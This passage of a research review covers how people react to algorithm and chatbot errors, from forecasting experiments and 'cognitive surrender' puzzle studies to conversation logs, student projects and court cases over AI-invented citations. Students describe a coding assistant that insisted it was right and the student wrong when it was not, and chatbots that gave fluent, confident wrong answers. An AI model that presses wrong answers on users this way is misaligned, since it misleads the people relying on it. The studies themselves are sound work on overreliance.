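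Some algorithms learn from their errors, but the model in Dietvorst's studies was a fixed formula, so people who thought it wouldn't learn were right. They were too hopeful that the human would improve. In the study where all 206 participants saw both forecasters, people's average error was 29.1 percentiles during the practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's error stayed at about 22.6. People had learned almost nothing about forecasting from fifteen rounds of feedback.

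### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments find the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise their estimate. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and changes her answer to 153 has moved halfway, so she has given the advice a weight of 50%.

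In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, and those who thought it came from people gave it 30%. The pattern was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

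They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice. These experts on judgement apparently took algorithm aversion to mean a general dislike of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues had not claimed.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model, or were indifferent, before they saw it perform. Logg and colleagues repeated that part of the airline study with 403 new people. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment.

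But people don't always prefer an algorithm they haven't seen err. In one of Reich's studies, only 26.7% of participants chose an algorithm over a psychologist when they had no record of either's performance. One explanation is that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks. In another of Reich's studies, participants trusted an algorithm less, relative to a human expert, for predicting personality than for recommending a medical treatment. However, they favoured the human for both tasks, and Logg's participants favoured an algorithm for predicting romantic attraction, a very subjective task.

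Who the human adviser is seems to matter at least as much. Logg compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, while Reich compared one with a psychologist or a doctor. A person could consistently prefer an algorithm to a stranger from the internet and a doctor to an algorithm. A study could separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same and varying only whether the human adviser was an expert.

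People's own expertise also affects how much they rely on algorithms. When 70 American national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source, including an algorithm they had not seen err. Laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm's advice and ended up more accurate than the professionals who received the same advice.

An error does not always turn people against a machine. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people who had seen a computer err still agreed more with its arguments than with a human's. Dijkstra's participants judged arguments, which can sound convincing when wrong. Dietvorst's participants saw each forecast next to the true result, so they couldn't miss the mistakes.

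People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms less than they should. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 others. An average of that many guesses is usually far better than one person's guess, so people should have adopted the advice almost completely. They gave it a weight of 34%. They gave advice from a single person less weight, 24%, but that was closer to the weight it should have had.

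### Bidding for an AI tool

Anthis and colleagues had people bid to use an AI tool for drawing diagrams after seeing it fail one, three or five times in ten attempts. People also earned ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether one of those attempts would succeed. The bids give a finer measure of how much errors reduce reliance than a choice between a person and an algorithm, which shows only which one someone prefers.

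For each new diagram participants bid on, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much could use the tool and paid the price drawn, not their bid. The best strategy was to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them. A lower bid could make them miss out at a price they would have accepted, and a higher one could make them pay more than the tool was worth to them.

If a person doesn't mind risk and expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she has just seen, the chance is worth that rate times the 50-cent reward for a success. The table compares this value with the average bids. The last column uses the formula for a uniform prior, which is more cautious because ten attempts are a small sample.

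| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the observed rate | Value from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents | 42 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents | 33 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more failures bid less, but their bids fell by less than the calculated value of the chance. From the first row to the last, that value fell by 20 cents, or 17 with the cautious formula, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. People bid too little for the tool that had failed once and nearly the right amount for the one that had failed half the time.

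People in this experiment don't seem to have given up on the tool as soon as it erred. Those who saw one failure bid low, but so did everyone else, and nobody saw a tool without failures. We therefore can't tell how much the first failure lowered bids, which is where we would expect an effect if people believed that a machine is either perfect or broken.

The comparison with these values is also rough. Participants had watched the tool follow instructions that someone else had supposedly written, but in the second part they wrote their own. Someone who doubted their ability to describe a diagram had good reason to bid less than the tool's record suggested. The new diagrams also varied in difficulty, so the tool's chance of success on any one of them could differ from its earlier success rate.

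Dislike of risk, which leads many people to pay less than the average value of a gamble, can't explain the whole pattern. It should reduce bids only slightly for a 90% chance of success, which is nearly safe, and more for a 50% chance. But bids were 18 cents too low at 90% and only 4 cents too low at 50%. Some participants may have found the bidding confusing, although none said so, and picked a number near the middle. Guesses spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents would average about 25 regardless of the tool's record, making the three groups look more alike.

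Anthis and colleagues also tested whether people penalize a machine more for silly mistakes than for understandable ones. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams, such as a few boxes in a row, for half of the participants and on the most complex ones for the rest. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more because such failures are more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. Two earlier studies had found that people judge a system to be less accurate when it fails at something easy.

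The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, so it may have missed a smaller one. On a questionnaire, people rated AI as less useful to them after failures on easy diagrams, by a small but statistically significant amount.

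Perhaps people didn't mind the odd pattern because they could see it. The attempts ran in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the failures were grouped at one end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how clearly users can see where a tool fails, whether or not it fails where a person would. We rely on calculators, although they are unlike us, because we know what they can and can't do. A user who noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, so her average bid might not change.

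Chatbot errors rarely follow such a clear pattern. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" doesn't see nine other attempts sorted by difficulty, so they can't easily work out which questions to avoid. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with failures that follow a hidden pattern or no pattern, which they expect would lower bids more than failing at easy tasks did.

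How people react to AI mistakes may depend on how closely they follow AI. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about it, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. They also bid about nine cents less than people who followed AI closely and had seen the same failures. The researchers found this by searching many subgroups, and although they corrected for multiple comparisons, it needs a separate test. If the result holds up, a ridiculous mistake would put off newcomers most and have little effect on people who already know about errors like miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

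## Experiments in which people accept wrong answers from AI

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people knew when the machine was wrong because the researchers showed them the true result after each forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax usually isn't shown the correct answer afterward, so they may never find out that the chatbot was wrong. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave people wrong answers from an AI system without telling them the answers were wrong, and measured how often people accepted them.

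### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly.

In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. In a survey reported in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this was one of the three questions, out of seven, that people most often got wrong.

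Shaw and Nave put a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

In the first study, held in a university laboratory, the 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with one solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those two figures include the puzzles for which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When people did open it, they accepted 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their underreliance rate was therefore about 7% and their overreliance rate about 80%, close to User A's rates in the worked example.

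Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Across the three studies, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they rejected it and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

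Many people who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. In the first study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, and people opened the chat for 52.8% of them. If having a chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. Out of every 100 of those puzzles, people accepted about 80 wrong answers, but they would have solved only about 27 of the 80 on their own.

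Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't show that someone failed to scrutinise it. If a participant thought about the bat-and-ball problem for a minute and settled on 10 cents before opening the chat, Shaw and Nave would still count her acceptance of that answer as surrender.

Relying on the chatbot can be reasonable even if it is often wrong. Based on the first study's figures, people do better with a chatbot than without one if it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people used it the same way, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles. Deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right, though Wharton Executive Education (2026) concluded from the study that the danger was "deference to AI". Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational.

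Having a chatbot raised people's confidence by more than twice as much as it raised their accuracy. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without one, and solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

In this study, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chat more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. However, they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have raised their trust. People who did well on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers. Across the three studies, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking also accepted fewer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly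 reports that people who enjoy such thinking less were easier to persuade.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second study, 485 people had access to the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not seem to make people accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, since they accepted 72.3% with it and 74.6% without it. When all three studies were analyzed together, people surrendered more under time pressure, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.044).

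Under the time limit, people who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot's answers were right and 12.1% when they were wrong.

In the third study, 450 people worked on puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither the payments nor the feedback.

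| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers accepted after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People given payment and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often and also accepted slightly more of the right ones. They had become better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it less overall.

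Yet wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points (second column of the table), compared with about 12 for the others (first column), because they were trying harder and had more right answers to lose. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles, no better than the 64.2% they managed alone. The figures for working alone are rough, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

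Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell whether payment or feedback helped. A person might reject more wrong answers because money was at stake, or because she had just learned that the chatbot's last answer was wrong.

### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people who are unsure decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

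Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong. One of its answers was that Monica in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives an old Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota. In the first experiment, participants got live answers from the model, and about a tenth of requests failed. In the others, they saw wrong answers that the researchers had recorded earlier.

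In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with only 6% and 3% for people with AI. The last three experiments added a cash incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Said "I don't know" without AI | Said "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
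|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside each question automatically, like Google's AI Overviews. People declined to answer about as rarely as they did when they had to ask for the advice. In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence, which may have encouraged them to guess. That would explain why fewer of them declined to answer. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

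Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants consulted the AI on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, and paid participants consulted it on 4.5. Paid participants with AI also got more answers right, but they were still far less accurate than people without AI and far less willing to say "I don't know".

In the fourth experiment, paid participants without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 32% of the time, which works out to a loss of about half a cent per question. Paid participants with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost about 6 cents per question. Both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

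Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, we can't explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants could still have delegated sensibly, because they didn't know the advice was wrong. Under these payments, a person should answer whenever she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so most of their answers were probably sensible given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI, which was careless only if they had some reason to doubt it about film trivia.

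Still, AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Averaged over the unpaid groups, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so having the AI turned about 18 in every 100 answers from right to wrong. Some people may have given up an answer they half remembered. Others might have looked up the answer if the AI hadn't given them one, since they were working online and the researchers didn't track what else they consulted.

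### Warm chatbots and the decision to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did track what people consulted. 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer beside each one. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

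Half the participants saw a neutral chatbot and the rest saw a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants, which passed the test a few years later.

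The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the odds of accepting a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.057), so the study gives little reason to think warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. If warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, it would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy.

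The evidence on friendly manners is also mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists a 2025 experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers. Politeness made people less susceptible to them.

Warmth didn't clearly affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Differences between people mattered most. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. They were more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, which is a poor way to find out whether it is wrong.

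People were no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and visiting ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources disagree, so a person who checked could easily find a page with the same wrong answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the tools may not explain their higher accuracy.

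The participants were an unusual group, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which pages they visited, so some may have checked more than they would at home.

### Advisers that speak for an organisation

People have an extra reason to believe a chatbot that speaks for an organisation. An airline presumably knows its own refund policy, so a customer who asks its chatbot about refunds may see no need to check the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

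Blanchard and colleagues found that direct studies of how people respond to false statements from AI advisers are rare. Their review draws mostly on related research, such as studies of AI search tools and medical questions. It distinguishes whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion.

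The distinction affects how we explain overreliance. Suppose that 80 out of 100 customers act on a false statement about refunds. Perhaps none of the 80 suspected anything. Or perhaps 50 of the 100 were suspicious, but 20 of those didn't bother to check and 10 checked and misread the policy. The overreliance rate is 80% in both cases, but making people more suspicious would help far more in the first.

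Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the same organisation may both warn customers about errors and advertise its chatbot as reliable. Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to these messages together. An experimenter could show everyone the same false statement about refunds from an airline's chatbot, but display the airline's logo to only half of them, and record how many people opened the policy page before deciding whether to buy a ticket.

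### Noticing the error

People in Dietvorst's studies rejected a model that outperformed them, while people in these experiments accepted answers that were worse than their own. The simplest explanation is that people can only hold an error against a machine if they notice it. A forecast of 60 is plainly wrong when shown next to a true result of 85, but a chatbot gives its wrong answers in fluent sentences with reasons, so they look much like right ones.

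The designs fit this explanation. In Shaw and Nave's first two studies, people did not learn whether their answers were right. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues describe giving this feedback. When Shaw and Nave provided it, people accepted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Other evidence suggests that people mostly failed to notice the errors. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rated their confidence in each answer before getting any feedback, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Yazan's participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. But people did notice some errors, since participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected 20% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones.

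However, the third study is weak evidence for the effect of feedback, because people who got feedback also got paid. Payment alone made Marcoccia's participants ask the AI less often, although nobody told them that its answers were wrong. Some people may have had doubts all along and needed a reason to act on them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave plausible misinformation. The people who relied on it most sometimes hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway. They had at least suspected an error, so failure to notice errors can't fully explain why people accept wrong answers.

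The feedback also didn't produce algorithm aversion. If people had turned against the chatbot, they should have rejected more of its right answers, but they accepted slightly more of them. One reason may be that they could judge each answer separately, while Dietvorst's participants made a single choice for all ten forecasts. People can also check the answer to a puzzle, for example by adding up the prices of the bat and the ball, but they can't check a forecast of a student's marks until the student has earned them.

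The claim about fluent text is mostly a guess, because none of these experiments compared a wrong answer in fluent prose with the same answer given as a number alone. Yazan and colleagues varied the tone, but both of their chatbots wrote fluently. A better experiment would show some people only "10 cents" and others "10 cents" with a fluent explanation, then tell half of each group whether the answer was right. If fluency hides errors, people without feedback should accept the explained answer more often. If people turn against a machine because of feedback, those who get it should become more wary of later answers in either form.

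If people mostly react to the errors they notice, their opinion of a chatbot will depend on which errors they catch. Someone who notices it miscounting the letters in "strawberry" but misses its mistake about a tax threshold may conclude that it is bad at spelling and good at tax.

### Planted errors and small stakes

The researchers had to take deliberate steps to get wrong answers. Shaw and Nave instructed their chatbot to give wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were wrong about Monica's car but often right about the other films.

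The puzzles and questions also differ from most of what people ask chatbots. Puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test have wrong answers that tempt people even without a chatbot. Another of the film questions was about the colour of a cartoon turtle, which few people need to know. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that the experiments are a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

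Apart from the lottery, a mistake cost participants 20 cents at most. Payment made them check somewhat more carefully, and people might do the same when the question is about their medicine or savings. But they might also feel less able to judge the answer, and higher stakes alone won't enable someone to tell a good answer about drug doses from a bad one.

It is less clear how the high error rates affected the results. The chatbots in these experiments were wrong half the time or nearly always, which gave people more chances to become suspicious than a typical chatbot would. If people relax when errors are rare, they may accept an even larger share of an accurate chatbot's wrong answers, but they could still accept fewer wrong answers overall. For example, someone who accepts 80% of the wrong answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time would accept 40 wrong answers in 100 questions.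 If the chatbot were wrong only 10% of the time and she accepted 95% of its wrong answers, she would accept about 9.5.

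## How people respond to AI errors in real use

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions, and usually nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Researchers have studied how people respond to errors in these conditions by reading conversation records and asking users about their experiences. Court rulings are another source, because judges describe some of the AI errors that lawyers failed to catch.

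### Doubts in recorded conversations

Biswas and Lin took their 489,283 exchanges from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to take part. Each exchange was a chatbot's answer and the user's next message.

A language model sorted the users' messages. It set aside those that didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644. It labelled a message as checking if the user asked something like "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a different one, whether or not the user was right. If the user carried on without doing either, it labelled the message as accepting. Checks and challenges together made up 28.7% of messages.

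The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. People may be more likely to share a conversation in which the chatbot made a mistake, but the collections also differ in their users and chatbots. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 92% of the challenge labels, 89% of the check labels and 81% of the acceptance labels. Nobody measured how many challenges the labeling model had missed.

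The table shows how some features of an answer related to the user's next message. A figure of 2 would mean that the ratio of checks or challenges to acceptances was twice as high after answers with the feature as after comparable answers without it.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all or part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
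| Suggests checking or confirming the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeals to research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Uses confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Refusals had the strongest association with both reactions, so some of the challenges were probably complaints about unhelpful answers rather than false ones. How confident the chatbot sounded made little difference. These figures don't show that any feature caused the reaction, since a hard question may both lead to a hedged answer and make the user doubtful.

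The features were also poor predictors of what users did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a prediction based on them alone scored 0.55, and adding the topic, the model and the length of the answer raised the score only to 0.62. Whether the answer was wrong might have been a much better predictor, but Biswas and Lin had no record of that.

Users who wanted to check an answer rarely had much information to check it with. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The gap is large even allowing for possible errors in both figures. The 32% is probably too high, because the software that detected these appeals was wrong about a third of the time. The 1.3% may be too low, because the saved records can leave out links that users saw.

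After disputing one answer, users disputed the next answer 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. About three quarters of this gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, so most of it comes from some conversations being more argumentative throughout. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers they responded to. The rest of the gap may be caution after an error, similar to the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found when people saw a forecasting model err, or the chatbot may have repeated its mistake.

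These records are poorly suited to detecting algorithm aversion. Biswas and Lin could include only answers that got a reply, so any bad answer that made someone give up on the chatbot was left out.

How often users question a chatbot's answers seems to depend on more than how often the answers are wrong. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the answers from an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a late 2024 version of GPT-4o, the more capable model. They may have asked GPT-4o harder questions, or become more aware by then that chatbots make mistakes.

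Acceptance is even harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that applications for a grant close on Friday. One confirms the deadline on the agency's website, then asks the chatbot to draft the application. The other asks for the draft straight away. Their messages are identical, and both count as acceptance.

### Students stuck in code they didn't understand

Transcripts also can't show how people felt about an error. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. In teams of four or five, the students spent a semester designing and building a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Twenty of the students had never done web development.

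The students filled in three surveys, and eight of the 16 teams joined group discussions after the project ended. One researcher coded the discussions and written survey answers, then identified common themes with colleagues. This method can describe the students' experiences but can't show how common they were. The students were also speaking from memory in front of their teammates, and the researchers excluded teams whose members had fallen out.

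Some students said that AI got them started quickly but left them with code they couldn't follow. They would fix one error, get a new one, and not know whether they were any closer to a working program. When the moderator asked what they did with information they couldn't verify, one said they would try to keep going and another answered, "Cross your fingers". Four others nodded. When they were stuck, some asked a different AI model. The second model found the fault immediately for one student but gave another much the same answers as the first model.

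One student was ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge, and another was frustrated that it often produced code that didn't work. A third called it an "intelligent gaslighter" because it was often useful but insisted that it was right and the student was wrong. One student refused a change that the AI kept recommending, but reconsidered the decision because the AI seemed to know more. Several students no longer felt that the work was their own.

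At the end of the discussions, 31 students summed up the role of AI in a word or a metaphor, and many of their answers were positive. Students who already knew the programming tools described catching the AI's mistakes and telling it to fix them. A few students thought the project itself was pointless, so some of the gloom in the discussions may have had little to do with AI.

One team let AI write its code without checking it until the project, in a member's words, "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and afterwards they used AI more cautiously. The glaring failure made them more careful, but it also set back their own project, and they learned enough to judge the code. Someone who laughs at a screenshot of a stranger's AI error doesn't suffer that setback or learn how to judge the AI's work.

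### Who bears the cost

The people who laughed at Google's advice to put glue on pizza lost nothing by it, while the students lost hours of work before a deadline. If McGraw and Warren are right that we laugh only at things that seem harmless, we should expect the two groups to react differently. A program that keeps crashing the night before it is due isn't harmless to the student who has to hand it in, but a friend on another course might laugh at it.

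But the students differed from the onlookers in other ways too. Anyone who laughs at a chatbot for finding two r's in "strawberry" knows the right answer, so they can see why the wrong one is absurd. The students often knew that their code didn't work but not what was wrong with it. They also had little reason to feel superior, and one said nobody in their team felt they knew more than the AI. Even if the errors had caused them no trouble, they might not have found them funny.

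We could separate these explanations by showing programmers the same AI-written bug, explaining it to all of them, and making only half of them fix it before going home. If the extra work matters, those who had to fix the bug should be less amused.

The students could be funny about AI once the project was over and its errors couldn't do any more damage. One drew a picture comparing the coding assistant Copilot to a friend who seems really smart until you realise he doesn't know what he's talking about.

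### What surveys miss

Students in this study were more positive about AI in the surveys than in the discussions. After each of the project's two phases, nearly all the students who responded said that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals. The main negative result was that 15 of 37 students after the first phase, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture. Cassee and colleagues say that the multiple-choice answers showed little of the shame and detachment that students described in their own words.

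They also cite larger student surveys. In one, 84% of 349 students on a similar project course used generative AI, and more than 90% of those users found it useful. At another university, computing students grew more worried about relying too much on AI over three rounds of a survey. Heavy use and growing worry can apparently coexist, but these figures come from different students, so they don't show that the same people used AI more while trusting it less.

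People can worry about relying on AI without distrusting its answers. A student might worry about becoming dependent on AI because it is usually right, just as a driver might worry about losing her sense of direction because her satnav works well.

Students who are learning to program aren't typical of everyone who uses chatbots, so we can't infer from these surveys what share of all users have met an AI error or how many check the answers. A survey of the whole population would still miss the errors people didn't notice. One of the Victoria students said they probably didn't register how often AI was wrong. People may also say they check a chatbot's answers when they mean that they ask another chatbot.

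### Invented cases in court

Lawyers should be better placed to catch errors than students learning an unfamiliar tool, because they are trained to work with legal sources and can look up whether a case exists. They have also had plenty of warning. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by ChatGPT.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. More lawyers may have been using AI, and judges may have been looking harder for invented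 cases, so this more than tenfold increase doesn't show that lawyers had become more careless.

One case began as a trademark dispute in the New York court that decided *Mata*. In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, he sent a response that contained another false citation and appeared to be AI-written too. While the judge was still considering what to do, the lawyer filed a further brief that cited yet another invented case.

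The lawyer testified under oath in August 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, reports that he had found cases through an internet search and had AI review the brief three times. He never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, and noted that he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

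If looking up a case takes two minutes, the lawyer could have checked all 60 in two hours. The first false citations might have been an honest oversight, but by the time he filed the later ones, he knew that his method produced fakes. This doesn't show that warnings don't work, because a lawyer who starts checking citations after the first warning doesn't end up with a default judgment and a law firm writing about him.

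Penalties for lawyers who cite invented cases vary widely. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which a judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for misconduct that included citing four invented cases and making false statements to a judge about where she got them. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had also misrepresented real cases.

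These mistakes also harm people other than the lawyer who made them. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) said that invented cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputations of the judges named as their authors. Outsiders may find some of the invented cases funny, though the client who lost by default probably does not.

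Charlotin's count leaves out many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that many invented citations go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could easily find them.

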